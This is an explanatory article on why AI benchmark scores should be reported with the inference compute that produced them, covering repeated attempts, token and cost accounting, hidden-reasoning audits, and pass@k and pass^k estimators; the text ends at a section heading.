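# Reporting inference compute alongside AI benchmark scores

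## What a benchmark score is, and how extra computing can raise it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers, and an AI system's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, researchers use them to decide whether a new method works, and governments use them to judge what a model could do if misused. The score depends on both the model and its inference compute (also called test-time compute), which is the computing it uses while answering rather than during training. The same model can score much higher if the tester lets it work longer on each task or try each task several times. This mattered little when an attempt at a task cost a few cents, but some attempts now cost thousands of dollars, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much was spent to get it.

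### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. It reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running it picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. An answer to an exam question takes a few hundred or a few thousand of these steps. The simplest benchmarks involve only giving the model a question and grading its answer. The grader may be a short program, a person or another model.

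Many current benchmarks test agents instead. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines an agent as a system that works autonomously towards a goal, uses tools such as a web browser or a code executor, and runs in a loop where it decides each next step itself. The program around the model, called the scaffold, makes this possible by supplying prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks, the agent receives a bug report from a real open-source project, reads and edits the project's code, and passes if the project's tests then pass.

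A scaffold may call the model once or several hundred times for a task, so it can multiply the compute used without any change to the model. Leaderboards often list only the model's name, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A model normally chooses the next token by a random draw weighted by its probabilities, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. The same question can therefore produce different answers each time it is asked. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so one would expect identical answers every time.

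In practice they still differ. The lab traces this mainly to server load, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, whose size changes with traffic and slightly alters the arithmetic. Occasionally this changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

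In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Although nothing changed between runs, each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the gap. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. A lead of two or three points may therefore be entirely due to chance if each system was run only once.

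This randomness complicates measurement, but it is also why a second attempt can be worth the extra computing, since a model that always produced the same answer would gain nothing from trying again.

### Three ways to buy a higher score

One way is longer reasoning. Recent models write out working before they answer, and more working often gives a better answer. Developers usually offer a setting for this, called reasoning effort. NAAIMES advises evaluators that higher effort generally improves results at a higher cost, and that the improvement varies by subject and can be especially large in advanced mathematics. An agent can also use more compute by taking more steps, such as reading more files, running more tests and undoing more of its own mistakes. Both are serial spending, because all the compute goes into one long attempt.

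The tester can instead run several separate attempts and choose among the answers, which spends compute in parallel. The score then depends on the method of choosing as well as the number of attempts. A majority vote takes the most common answer, while best-of-n takes the answer that a selector scores highest. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model, reports three different but correct scores for o1 on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. The model averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, and scored 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts and 93% when a trained scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts.

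The remaining way is to allow retries with feedback. The system submits an answer, learns something about whether it was right, and tries again. Sometimes the feedback is a normal part of the job, such as when a programmer runs tests to see what still fails. In other evaluations it comes from the answer key. This is called oracle feedback, and it isn't available to a user whose problem nobody has solved. The difference can be large. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that resubmitting answers on one set of expert-level questions added 25.2 points with oracle feedback and 9.3 without it.

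Repeated attempts are the simplest of the three methods, and they can raise a score substantially. A model that is right 30% of the time on every task scores 30% with one attempt per task. If it gets five independent attempts and any correct answer counts, it misses a task only when all five fail, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Its score rises to about 83%, even though the model is no better than before.

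The score reaches 83% only if somebody can recognise the right answer among the five. Choosing one of the five at random brings it back to 30%. A majority vote helps if the wrong answers are scattered. But if every wrong attempt gives the same answer, the right answer wins only when it turns up at least three times. That happens for about 16% of tasks, so five times the computing would roughly halve the original 30% score.

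It also assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the model, which is never quite true. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, built on the open coding model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks with one attempt and 52.9% when one success in five attempts was enough. If the agent had a 34.4% chance of solving every task on each attempt, five attempts would have given 88%. The actual score was lower because the agent nearly always solved some tasks and almost never solved others, and retrying does little for either kind. It solved only 15.5% of tasks on all five attempts.

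Extra computing does not always raise a score. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information into a sensible hierarchy. For GPT-5.6 Terra running in the Codex scaffold, a higher reasoning effort changed the mean score by −1.0 points, which is within the noise. This is a fairly weak test of longer reasoning, since the higher setting used only 12% more tokens. A stronger test combined three attempts, which tripled token use. The score changed by −0.2 points with consensus and +0.5 points with majority vote. Using the reference answer to pick the best of the three added 4.5 points, so the attempts did include better answers that the voting methods failed to select.

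### From code generation to agents that run for days

The effect of repeated attempts became clear in code generation, where a computer can easily check the answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small programming problems with tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one program passed the tests for 70.2% of them. The score also depended on how a program was chosen from the attempts. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to pick the program, but only 44.5% when the program was the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token.

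Other researchers have used more attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, was still improving at a million attempts per problem. The paper's own best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of its tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The single-attempt record at the time was 43%, set by a system built on stronger models.

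Until September 2024, it was mostly researchers who applied heavy inference compute to a model, from outside. That month OpenAI built it into a product, o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs. OpenAI also published a plot showing that o1's AIME accuracy rose steadily with the time spent on each answer. Models of this type are now standard, but the length of their output varies widely. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score on its combined index at their highest settings. Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task, at a cost of $3.26, while Fable used about 78,000, at a cost of $7.63.

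Agents have since raised the spending by several orders of magnitude. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The leaderboard allows each attempt 10 billion tokens and seven days. In earlier testing without a time limit, one attempt at one of the largest tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI says many other software benchmarks stop an attempt at around $1 to $10.

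### Two opposite errors

When a benchmark report omits how much computing each model used, readers may credit a model with a lead that came from using more computing, or dismiss a model that reached its computing limit before it could finish.

The DeepSeek result shows how a comparison can mislead readers if it omits the number of attempts. With one attempt each, the DeepSeek model was 27 points behind, but someone who saw only 56% against 43% would conclude that it was clearly ahead. Brown and colleagues disclosed the 250 attempts, but many published comparisons disclose less. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, makes a matched budget a condition of any fair comparison, because otherwise a system can beat its baseline just by using more compute. It also cites an audit of well-known agent benchmark papers that found almost no disclosure of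 inference cost.

Researchers are obviously at risk of being misled, since they may build on a design that scored higher because it called the model more times. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) found that on HumanEval, simple baselines, such as calling the same model repeatedly, outperformed elaborate agent designs from the literature and cost much less. HumanEval is a single benchmark of short problems, and elaborate designs may well be worth using on longer tasks, but nobody can tell without a comparison at equal cost.

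Buyers need to know what they would get for the money they plan to spend. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the readers of evaluation reports. A high score reached at fifty times their budget is of little use to them. But making more attempts doesn't always cost more. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues paid a total of $10.80 for five DeepSeek attempts per task and solved 29.6% of the tasks, while one Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt per task cost a total of $51 and solved 26.7%. A buyer whose tests are good enough to identify the working fix should prefer the five DeepSeek attempts, but would need both the number of attempts and the price to make that comparison.

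A tight spending cap causes the opposite error. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one MirrorCode program, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The result passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, and Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. A $10 limit would have ended the attempt after 4% of that spending, and it would have been recorded as a failure. McFadyen and colleagues compare testing with such a tight cap to examining a human expert under severe time pressure.

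A cap does not lower a score that levels off before the cap is reached. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, considers a score at one fixed level of spending good enough for most purposes when scores level off early, but less useful when they keep rising. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats a score that was still rising when the test stopped as a lower bound on what the model can do.

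This error matters most to safety evaluators and the officials who rely on them. A model that fails a hacking task on a small compute budget may still succeed for an attacker who pays for a larger one. In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argued that single-number benchmarks obscure trends relevant to safety as well as capability, and that preparedness frameworks (the rules AI companies set themselves for handling dangerous capabilities) should account for realistic heavy use. Buyers can make the same mistake by passing over a model that would have finished a long job, and researchers can make it by reporting an ability as absent when the test was too short to show it. Unreported compute can also mislead safety evaluators, because a jump in a dangerous-capability score between two models may come partly from testing the newer one with a larger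 budget.

Fixing either error can cause the other. Holding every system to the same small budget removes the hidden advantage but cuts off tasks that need more. Giving every system a very large budget would largely solve both problems, but few evaluators can afford it. MirrorCode's leaderboard runs 30 tasks three times each, so testing one model would cost about $22,600 if every attempt cost $251, as in the example above.

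## Counting what a run spent

The MirrorCode run that cost $251 also took 14 hours, and Epoch AI could equally have measured it in tokens, turns or arithmetic operations. A run can be cheap but slow, or take few turns but use many tokens, so a comparison between two systems may depend on which unit the tester picks.

### Tokens, dollars, time, turns and operations

Token counts are the closest record of what the model itself did. They track compute fairly well within one model. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point to several measurements, including their own, in which energy use grew in proportion to output length. Token counts are a poor guide to compute across models, because a large model does far more arithmetic per token than a small one.

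The size of a token also varies. Each developer splits text into tokens with its own program, called a tokenizer, so the same page may take more tokens on one model than on another. Tokenizers can differ even between one company's models, as when Anthropic switched to a new one with Claude Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* uses one OpenAI tokenizer as the standard for measuring speed, but its prices generally refer to each model's own tokens. Recounting with a common tokenizer requires the text, though, and outsiders never see much of what a reasoning model writes.

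A dollar figure combines every kind of token and can include tools as well, but prices are business decisions. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists output from Claude Fable 5.2 at $40 per million tokens, with a price of $20 for batch processing and $80 for a fast mode that delivers tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly. Input prices change by the same factors, so the same token counts can produce bills that differ fourfold. Prices also change between versions and have fallen steeply over the years for a given level of ability. A company can also sell below cost to win customers or run promotions, which Anthropic explicitly keeps separate from its list prices. A system may therefore look efficient when measured in dollars but inefficient when measured in tokens, or the reverse.

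Elapsed time, also called wall-clock time, matters to anyone waiting for an answer, and it is the only one of these units that includes delays from slow tools. But it doesn't show how much computing ran in parallel. Ten six-minute attempts use the same compute whether they run in sequence, taking an hour, or in parallel, taking six minutes. Elapsed time also depends on the hardware, the server load, and which part of the wait the tester counts. The "time per task" that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in June is decode time, the time the model takes to produce tokens, so it excludes the time an agent waits for a test suite to finish. It ranged from 1.5 minutes for Grok 4.3 to 13.5 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

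Scaffolds can easily count and cap turns. A turn is usually one call to the model plus any tool use that follows, and a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* puts agent tasks at 20 to 100 turns. But one turn may contain fifty tokens or fifty thousand, and the definition of a turn varies. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* counts a whole loop of tool calls and results as a single turn, so two testers could truthfully report the same run as 80 turns or as one.

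Counting arithmetic operations measures computation directly, regardless of price. A common rule of thumb is two operations per token for each parameter (a number the model learned in training) that the model uses on that token. This rule underestimates the total for very long inputs, because relating each token to all the earlier ones adds work. Anyone running an open model can make this estimate, but most developers of closed models do not publish the parameter count, so outsiders can only guess. The estimate also leaves out computation done by tools.

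### What belongs in the total

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates the tokens in a single model call into five kinds: input processed afresh, input read from a cache, input written to a cache, hidden reasoning, and visible output. A cache stores the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so the next request can reuse them if it begins with the same text. Caching matters a great deal for agents, which send their whole history back to the model at every step.

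The total should also include calls that produced nothing useful. Du and colleagues count calls that fail or stop partway after the provider has accepted them, and give each retry its own identifier so that it is counted separately from the call it replaced. Benchmark reports are often less careful. *Reporting Cost, Latency, and Failure Together*, an essay from The AI Research Center (TAIRC), describes how a report's figures can each be accurate but cover different sets of attempts. The cost figure covers every call, the time figure covers only calls that returned something, and the quality figure covers only answers that the grader could read. The essay recommends dividing the total cost by the number of acceptable answers, so that the cost of failed attempts is included. If an agent needs three $2 runs to produce one acceptable result, that result cost $6.

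Tokens spent on checking answers belong in the system's total when the checking helps produce the final answer. A model that picks among ten answers, or reads a draft and sends it back for another try, is part of the system under test, and a user who wanted the same score would have to pay for its tokens. If a model only marks the final answer, it is part of the test, and the tester bears its cost.

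Tools add charges of their own. On Anthropic's price list, a web search costs one cent plus the tokens in the results, and a hosted agent session costs eight cents an hour. Tool descriptions also add tokens, since the model has to read them with each request. Anthropic's browser tools add about 6,600 input tokens to a request, or 330,000 over 50 requests, not including the content of any web pages. Caching lowers the price of most of these tokens, but they still belong in the count. For an agent that does machine-learning research, the experiments it launches can easily cost more than its tokens, in which case a report that gives only the model bill would miss most of the spending.

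A count of what a run spent is most likely to omit retries, discarded attempts, selector calls and tool fees. Cached input has also been left out. Artificial Analysis began reporting it, and its effect on cost, only in June 2026.

### A 50-turn example

Suppose an agent takes 50 turns to fix a bug. At each turn, its scaffold sends the model the full history so far, which grows by 2,000 tokens a turn as the agent reads files and sees test results. The input at turn *t* is therefore 2,000·*t* tokens, reaching 100,000 at the last turn. The agent writes 500 tokens per turn, including its reasoning.

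The input adds up to 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 1,275 = 2,550,000 tokens. Only 100,000 of these are new, and the model has already processed the other 2,450,000 at least once. The output is 50 × 500 = 25,000 tokens. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the prices Anthropic charges for several Sonnet models, the bill depends mostly on how the provider charges for the repeated text.

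| Type of token | Tokens | No caching | Repeated input at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 100,000 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Repeated input | 2,450,000 | $7.35 | $0.74 |
| Output | 25,000 | $0.38 | $0.38 |
| Total | 2,575,000 | $8.03 | $1.41 |

(The rows are rounded separately, so they do not add up exactly.)

The agent did the same work in both cases, but one bill is nearly six times the other. Readers could not tell which bill applied from a report that gave only "2.6 million tokens" or only the two list prices.

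The real bill would differ a little from both. Anthropic charges 25% extra to write text into a cache that lasts five minutes, which brings the cheaper total to about $1.49. If a slow test suite keeps the agent waiting longer than that, the cache expires and the scaffold has to store the history again, which adds about 34 cents late in the run. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges a fortieth of the input price for cached text rather than a tenth. The same token counts would then cost $2.49 with caching, while an estimate from the headline prices, which ignore caching, would be $21.40, more than eight times as much.

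Total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. At 100 turns the same agent would use 10.1 million input tokens, about four times as many. When Artificial Analysis raised the turn limit on one of its agent benchmarks from 100 to 250, it let an agent of this kind use about six times as much input.

### Why outsiders often cannot check the count

A tester usually gets token counts from the provider, in a usage record sent with each response, and cannot verify the largest part, the hidden reasoning tokens. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a record from OpenAI's o4-mini that lists 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were reasoning that the customer never saw. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports measured averages of 25 to 46 reasoning tokens per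 answer token on four OpenAI models of the time.

Other companies do much the same. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning. Its newer models return no reasoning text by default, and a developer who asks for it gets a summary written by a different model. The company charges for the full reasoning either way, and warns that the billed token count will not match the visible text.

A tester can also miss hidden tokens by logging the wrong fields. In *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer using an outdated Google software library recorded 1,107 input tokens and 1,193 output tokens for a call with a stated total of 4,598. The other 2,298 tokens, which the developer took to be reasoning, had no field of their own, so adding up the visible fields would have missed half of the call's tokens.

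Finished products built on these models reveal even less. Sun and colleagues describe agent services in which several models plan, exchange messages and use tools before the user sees anything. Many of these services charge by subscription or in credits. Manus, for example, sold 1,900 credits for $19 a month, enough for two or three complex tasks. Some products also run several attempts internally and choose one answer to return, which a tester would record as a single attempt.

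### What the proposed audits can detect

Since 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to check token counts, mainly to protect customers from overcharging. The basic difficulty is that a false count leaves no trace in the answer, as Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *IMMACULATE*.

Even visible text does not show how many tokens a model used, because the model can build the same word from different tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, which a dishonest provider could report as four. They propose charging by the character, which would remove the incentive to inflate the count. A follow-up paper, *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), offers a statistical test for this kind of cheating. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model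 would normally use to write that text and compares the estimate with the reported number. The test caught simulated cheats within about 70 answers while keeping the chance of accusing an honest provider below 5%. However, the auditor needs the model's next-token probabilities, and the test detects only false splitting of text that the auditor can read.

Hidden reasoning is harder to count. In *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the provider makes a numerical fingerprint of every reasoning token and commits to the full set in advance. An outside auditor then checks whether a sample of the fingerprints belong to the set and relate to the answer. This detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were fake. Wang and colleagues add that it misses repeated passages. Their method, PALACE, estimates the length of the reasoning from the question and answer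 alone. In one test, 63.81% of its estimates fell within 33% of the true length. That is accurate enough to raise suspicion about a doubled bill, but not about a 10% surcharge on a single answer.

PALACE also learns from example data that the provider supplies, and *CoIn* depends on the provider's fingerprints. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested these two methods and the statistical test, and found that a dishonest provider could report false counts and still pass all three, because the evidence comes from the provider being audited.

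Newer proposals would tie the count to the computation itself. Guo and colleagues would have the provider commit cryptographically to its model and the steps of its computation, then prove that it handled a small random sample of requests correctly. This slows the service by about 1%. The method assumes that a dishonest provider misreports at least 10% of requests and cannot tell which requests are the auditor's. In their example, an auditor whose check catches 1% of false answers would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of exposing the provider. A provider that misreported a single benchmark run would probably escape detection. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) notes that such methods may offer probabilities rather than full proof.

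Du and colleagues' protocol, TokenProv, covers the chain of companies that may stand between a user and a model. The agent software, the broker that routes its requests and the model provider all sign records of each call, and an auditor matches the calls to the bill one by one. This can reveal calls that the broker billed twice or left out. Checking the number of tokens in a call also requires either protected hardware or a cryptographic proof from the provider. The auditor can check only the records it receives, so it cannot detect a call that nobody recorded.

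All of this would help customers more than benchmark readers, because most of the audits look for counts that are too high, which raise bills. A developer that wants its new model to look efficient would benefit from a count that is too low, and when it publishes figures from its own tests, there is no invoice to check them against. An evaluator who runs an open model on their own machines can count every token, but for a closed model they should probably label the reasoning count as the provider's figure for now.

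### Comparing costs when prices move

Even an accurate dollar figure goes out of date. *FEval-TTC* (Rumiantsev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for methods that use extra compute on reasoning questions. It stores 40 answers per question from each of twelve models, and three per question from o3-mini, across sixteen datasets. Researchers can test a new way of choosing among answers on the stored ones instead of paying for new ones. A majority vote over 20 answers could take seven hours with one of the models, but it takes seconds with stored answers.

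The cost comes from a fixed formula:

cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

Prices are in dollars per million tokens as of 2 June 2025. All methods are compared using the same answers and the same prices, so a newer method can't look cheaper merely because it was tested after prices fell. The dollar amounts are useful for ranking methods, but a buyer can't use them to determine what a method costs today.

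The formula is deliberately simple and ignores caching and the cost of a selector. On AQuA, a set of arithmetic questions, majority vote and best-of-n over 20 answers from the model Mixtral 8x22B are both listed at $1.76, but best-of-n actually costs more if its selector is another model. Stored answers also can't replace an agent's run, because what the agent reads at each step depends on what it did before.

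Artificial Analysis reports what current models cost to run at current prices. For each benchmark in its index, it multiplies the number of fresh input, cache read, cache write, reasoning and answer tokens by the price of each type and adds up the results. It divides the total by the number of tasks, then averages across benchmarks using the index's weights. It uses either the developer's own price or the median price across the companies that host the model. In June 2026, the results ranged from $0.04 per task for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $3.25 for Claude Fable 5.

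This is a sound method, since it is based on the tokens each model actually used. But the average covers very different kinds of work. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 of the index gives a 15% weight to 3,000 factual questions and the same weight to 91 long office assignments. Few buyers have that mix of tasks. The cost per task can also change with a new version of the index, even if the models and prices stay the same.

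The company also publishes a "blended price" per million tokens, which is easy to confuse with the measured cost. It assumes seven cached input tokens and two fresh ones for every output token, but the 50-turn example had 98 cached and four fresh. At the same prices, the blended price would be $2.31 per million tokens, which would put the cost of that run at about $5.95 instead of the actual $1.41.

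### The least a report should give

A report should give at least the raw token counts by type, the price list with its date, and the elapsed time. The counts matter most because readers can convert them to dollars at new prices or caching discounts, but can't recover them from a dollar total. The counts should separate fresh input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and visible output, and cover every attempt and selector call, including discarded ones. The price list should show whether batch, fast or promotional rates applied, and tool fees and experiments should have their own lines. Elapsed time should run from the start of the task to the final answer, with the number of parallel attempts noted.

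## Scoring several attempts at the same task

An evaluator who has run a model ten times on every task, and counted the compute used by all the runs, still has to combine the results into a score. Several standard methods exist, and they can give very different scores for the same attempts.

### Five scores and the questions they answer

Suppose a model tries one mathematics problem ten times. Three attempts give the correct answer, four give the same wrong answer, and the other three each give a different wrong answer. The model's pass@1 on this problem is the share of correct attempts, 30%. A score that requires at least one success in ten attempts counts the problem as solved, and a score that requires ten successes counts it as failed. A majority vote returns the wrong answer that came up four times. Best-of-n succeeds only if the selector gives its highest mark to one of the three correct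 answers.

| Score | What it measures | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Average share of attempts that are correct | How often does a user who asks once get a correct answer? |
| pass@k | Chance that at least one of k attempts is correct | Can the system produce a correct answer within k attempts, if somebody can recognise it? |
| pass^k | Chance that all k attempts are correct | Can users rely on the system every time? |
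| Majority vote | Accuracy of the most common answer | How accurate is the system when nobody can check its answers? |
| Best-of-n | Accuracy of the answer that a selector scores highest | How accurate are the model and this selector together? |

Evaluators compute each score per task and average it over the benchmark. Pass^k is never higher than pass@1, which is never higher than pass@k. As k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall, so readers can't interpret either score unless the report gives k.

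The "1" in pass@1 means that the user gets one attempt at the task. The evaluator can still run the test many times, and an average over ten runs estimates pass@1 better than a single run does. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely give the number of runs.

Majority voting needs answers that can match exactly, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters better than programs or essays. Best-of-n works on any type of answer, but its selector may score something other than correctness, such as style or safety.

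### From writing code to serving customers

Pass@k comes from code generation. Researchers used to grade a generated program by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, which is a poor measure because very different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues, who introduced Codex, ran each program against tests instead. They counted a problem as solved if any of k programs passed, a rule they took from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, and added a better way to estimate the result.

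The rule makes sense for a programmer who already has the tests, but less so for an agent that changes airline bookings, because a wrong attempt has already affected a customer.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work of this kind. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent talks to a customer played by another model, looks up and changes records, and has to follow the company's written policy. The agent passes if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the required information. Every trial of a task starts from the same request, but the conversation takes a different course each time. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

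If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 2% (0.61⁸), so GPT-4o must have solved some of them very reliably and others rarely.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to run five attempts per task and see whether any succeeds. This gives the right value on average, but it is noisy, because each task yields only a yes or a no. (The handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls this method biased as well, but Chen and colleagues show that it isn't.)

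Chen and colleagues instead run a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and work out what would have happened with every possible group of k attempts from those n. Let C(n, k) be the number of different groups of k that can come from n attempts. Only n − c attempts failed, so C(n − c, k) of the groups contain nothing but failures. The estimate of pass@k is the share of groups with at least one success:

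pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With ten attempts, three of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five. Of these, 21 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. If there are fewer than k failures, every group includes a success and the estimate is 1.

This is correct on average because, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, every group of k attempts has probability (1 − p)^k of failing completely. The average share of failed groups across repeated experiments is therefore also (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues prove the same result by summing over all possible values of c.

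For large n, the group counts become too big for ordinary computer arithmetic, so the usual code multiplies c factors of the form 1 − k/i, with i running from n − c + 1 to n. In the example, (1 − 5/8) × (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10) = 1/12, which equals 21/252.

Putting the observed success rate straight into the probability formula overstates the chance that every attempt fails. With three successes in ten attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832, as the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. This is equivalent to drawing five attempts from the pool of ten and putting each one back before the next draw, so the same failure can count several times, whereas five real attempts would all be separate.

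The table below shows the effect for a model whose true success rate is 30% and whose true pass@5 is therefore 0.832.

| Correct attempts out of 10 | How often this happens | Chen and colleagues' estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.1% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 23.3% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.996 | 0.969 |
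| 6 or more | 4.7% | 1.000 | 0.990 or more |
| Average | | 0.832 | 0.760 |

Averaged over all possible outcomes, the plug-in estimate is about seven points too low, because an unlucky set of attempts lowers it more than an equally lucky set raises it. It is exactly right in the row with three successes only because those ten attempts happened to match the true rate.

The bias shrinks as n grows, so two laboratories that test the same model with the plug-in formula would report different scores if one of them ran more attempts. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even with more than five times as many attempts as k. They used 200 attempts per task for values of k up to 100.

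The matching estimate of pass^k is the share of groups that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With three successes in ten attempts and k = 2, the estimate is 3/45, or 6.7%. Squaring the success rate instead gives 9%. This shortcut overstates a system's reliability on average because it can count the same success twice.

Both estimates are right on average but can be far off for a single task, especially when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials, and interprets its pass^8 of 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But one more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and one fewer would have lowered it to zero. An agent with a true success rate of 80% has a 17% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The estimate becomes useful only when the evaluator averages it over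 many tasks or runs many more than k attempts.

The formulas also assume that the attempts are independent, so they do not apply to retries in which the agent remembers its earlier failures. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the cruder mistake of treating the test cases for one program as separate attempts. A program that passes nine of its ten tests counts as one failed attempt, not as nine successes in ten attempts.

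*What Broke & Why* recommends drawing many attempts once and estimating pass@1, pass@8 and pass@64 from the same set, which takes much less compute than a new run for each k. The drawback is that every estimate then uses the same temperature, and the best temperature can depend on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, Chen and colleagues found that it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes attempts more varied, which helps when only one of many needs to succeed but hurts when there is only one attempt. Developers who tune the temperature separately for each k will get higher scores than those who use one temperature throughout, so the report should state which method they used.

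### Why equal averages can hide different systems

Consider two systems that both have a pass@1 of 30%. System A has a 30% chance of success on every task. System B always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| System B | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A leaderboard that lists only pass@1 would show Systems A and B tied. But System A is the better choice for someone with a reliable checker and money for five attempts, while System B is better for someone who needs the same result every time and can learn which tasks to give it.

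Real agents fall between the two. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none, which provides much the same information as the two extra columns. For tasks in the middle group, more attempts can raise pass@k but also lower pass^k.

Raising a benchmark's overall pass@1 to the power k does not give pass^k, because tasks differ in difficulty. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that the power rule requires independent runs, and that real runs often deviate from the rule. Even when runs are independent, the rule holds only for each task separately. For System B, applying it to the overall pass@1 would give 0.2%, when the true figure is 30%.

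Pass^k also mixes accuracy with consistency. An agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent but has a pass^k of zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures consistency of outcomes separately from accuracy. It also measures whether an agent takes similar steps and has similar costs from run to run. Consistent costs matter for budgeting, since an agent that always succeeds may still cost $2 on one run and $20 on the next.

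Some scores fall between pass@k and pass^k. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives formulas for G-Pass@k, which requires at least a chosen fraction of the k attempts to be correct. The score equals pass@k at the lowest fraction, where one success is enough, and pass^k at the highest, where every attempt must succeed. A variant called mG-Pass@k averages the score over fractions from one half to one. These scores are useful for work that can tolerate an occasional error, but a reader needs to know the fraction as well as k.

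### Picking one answer from many

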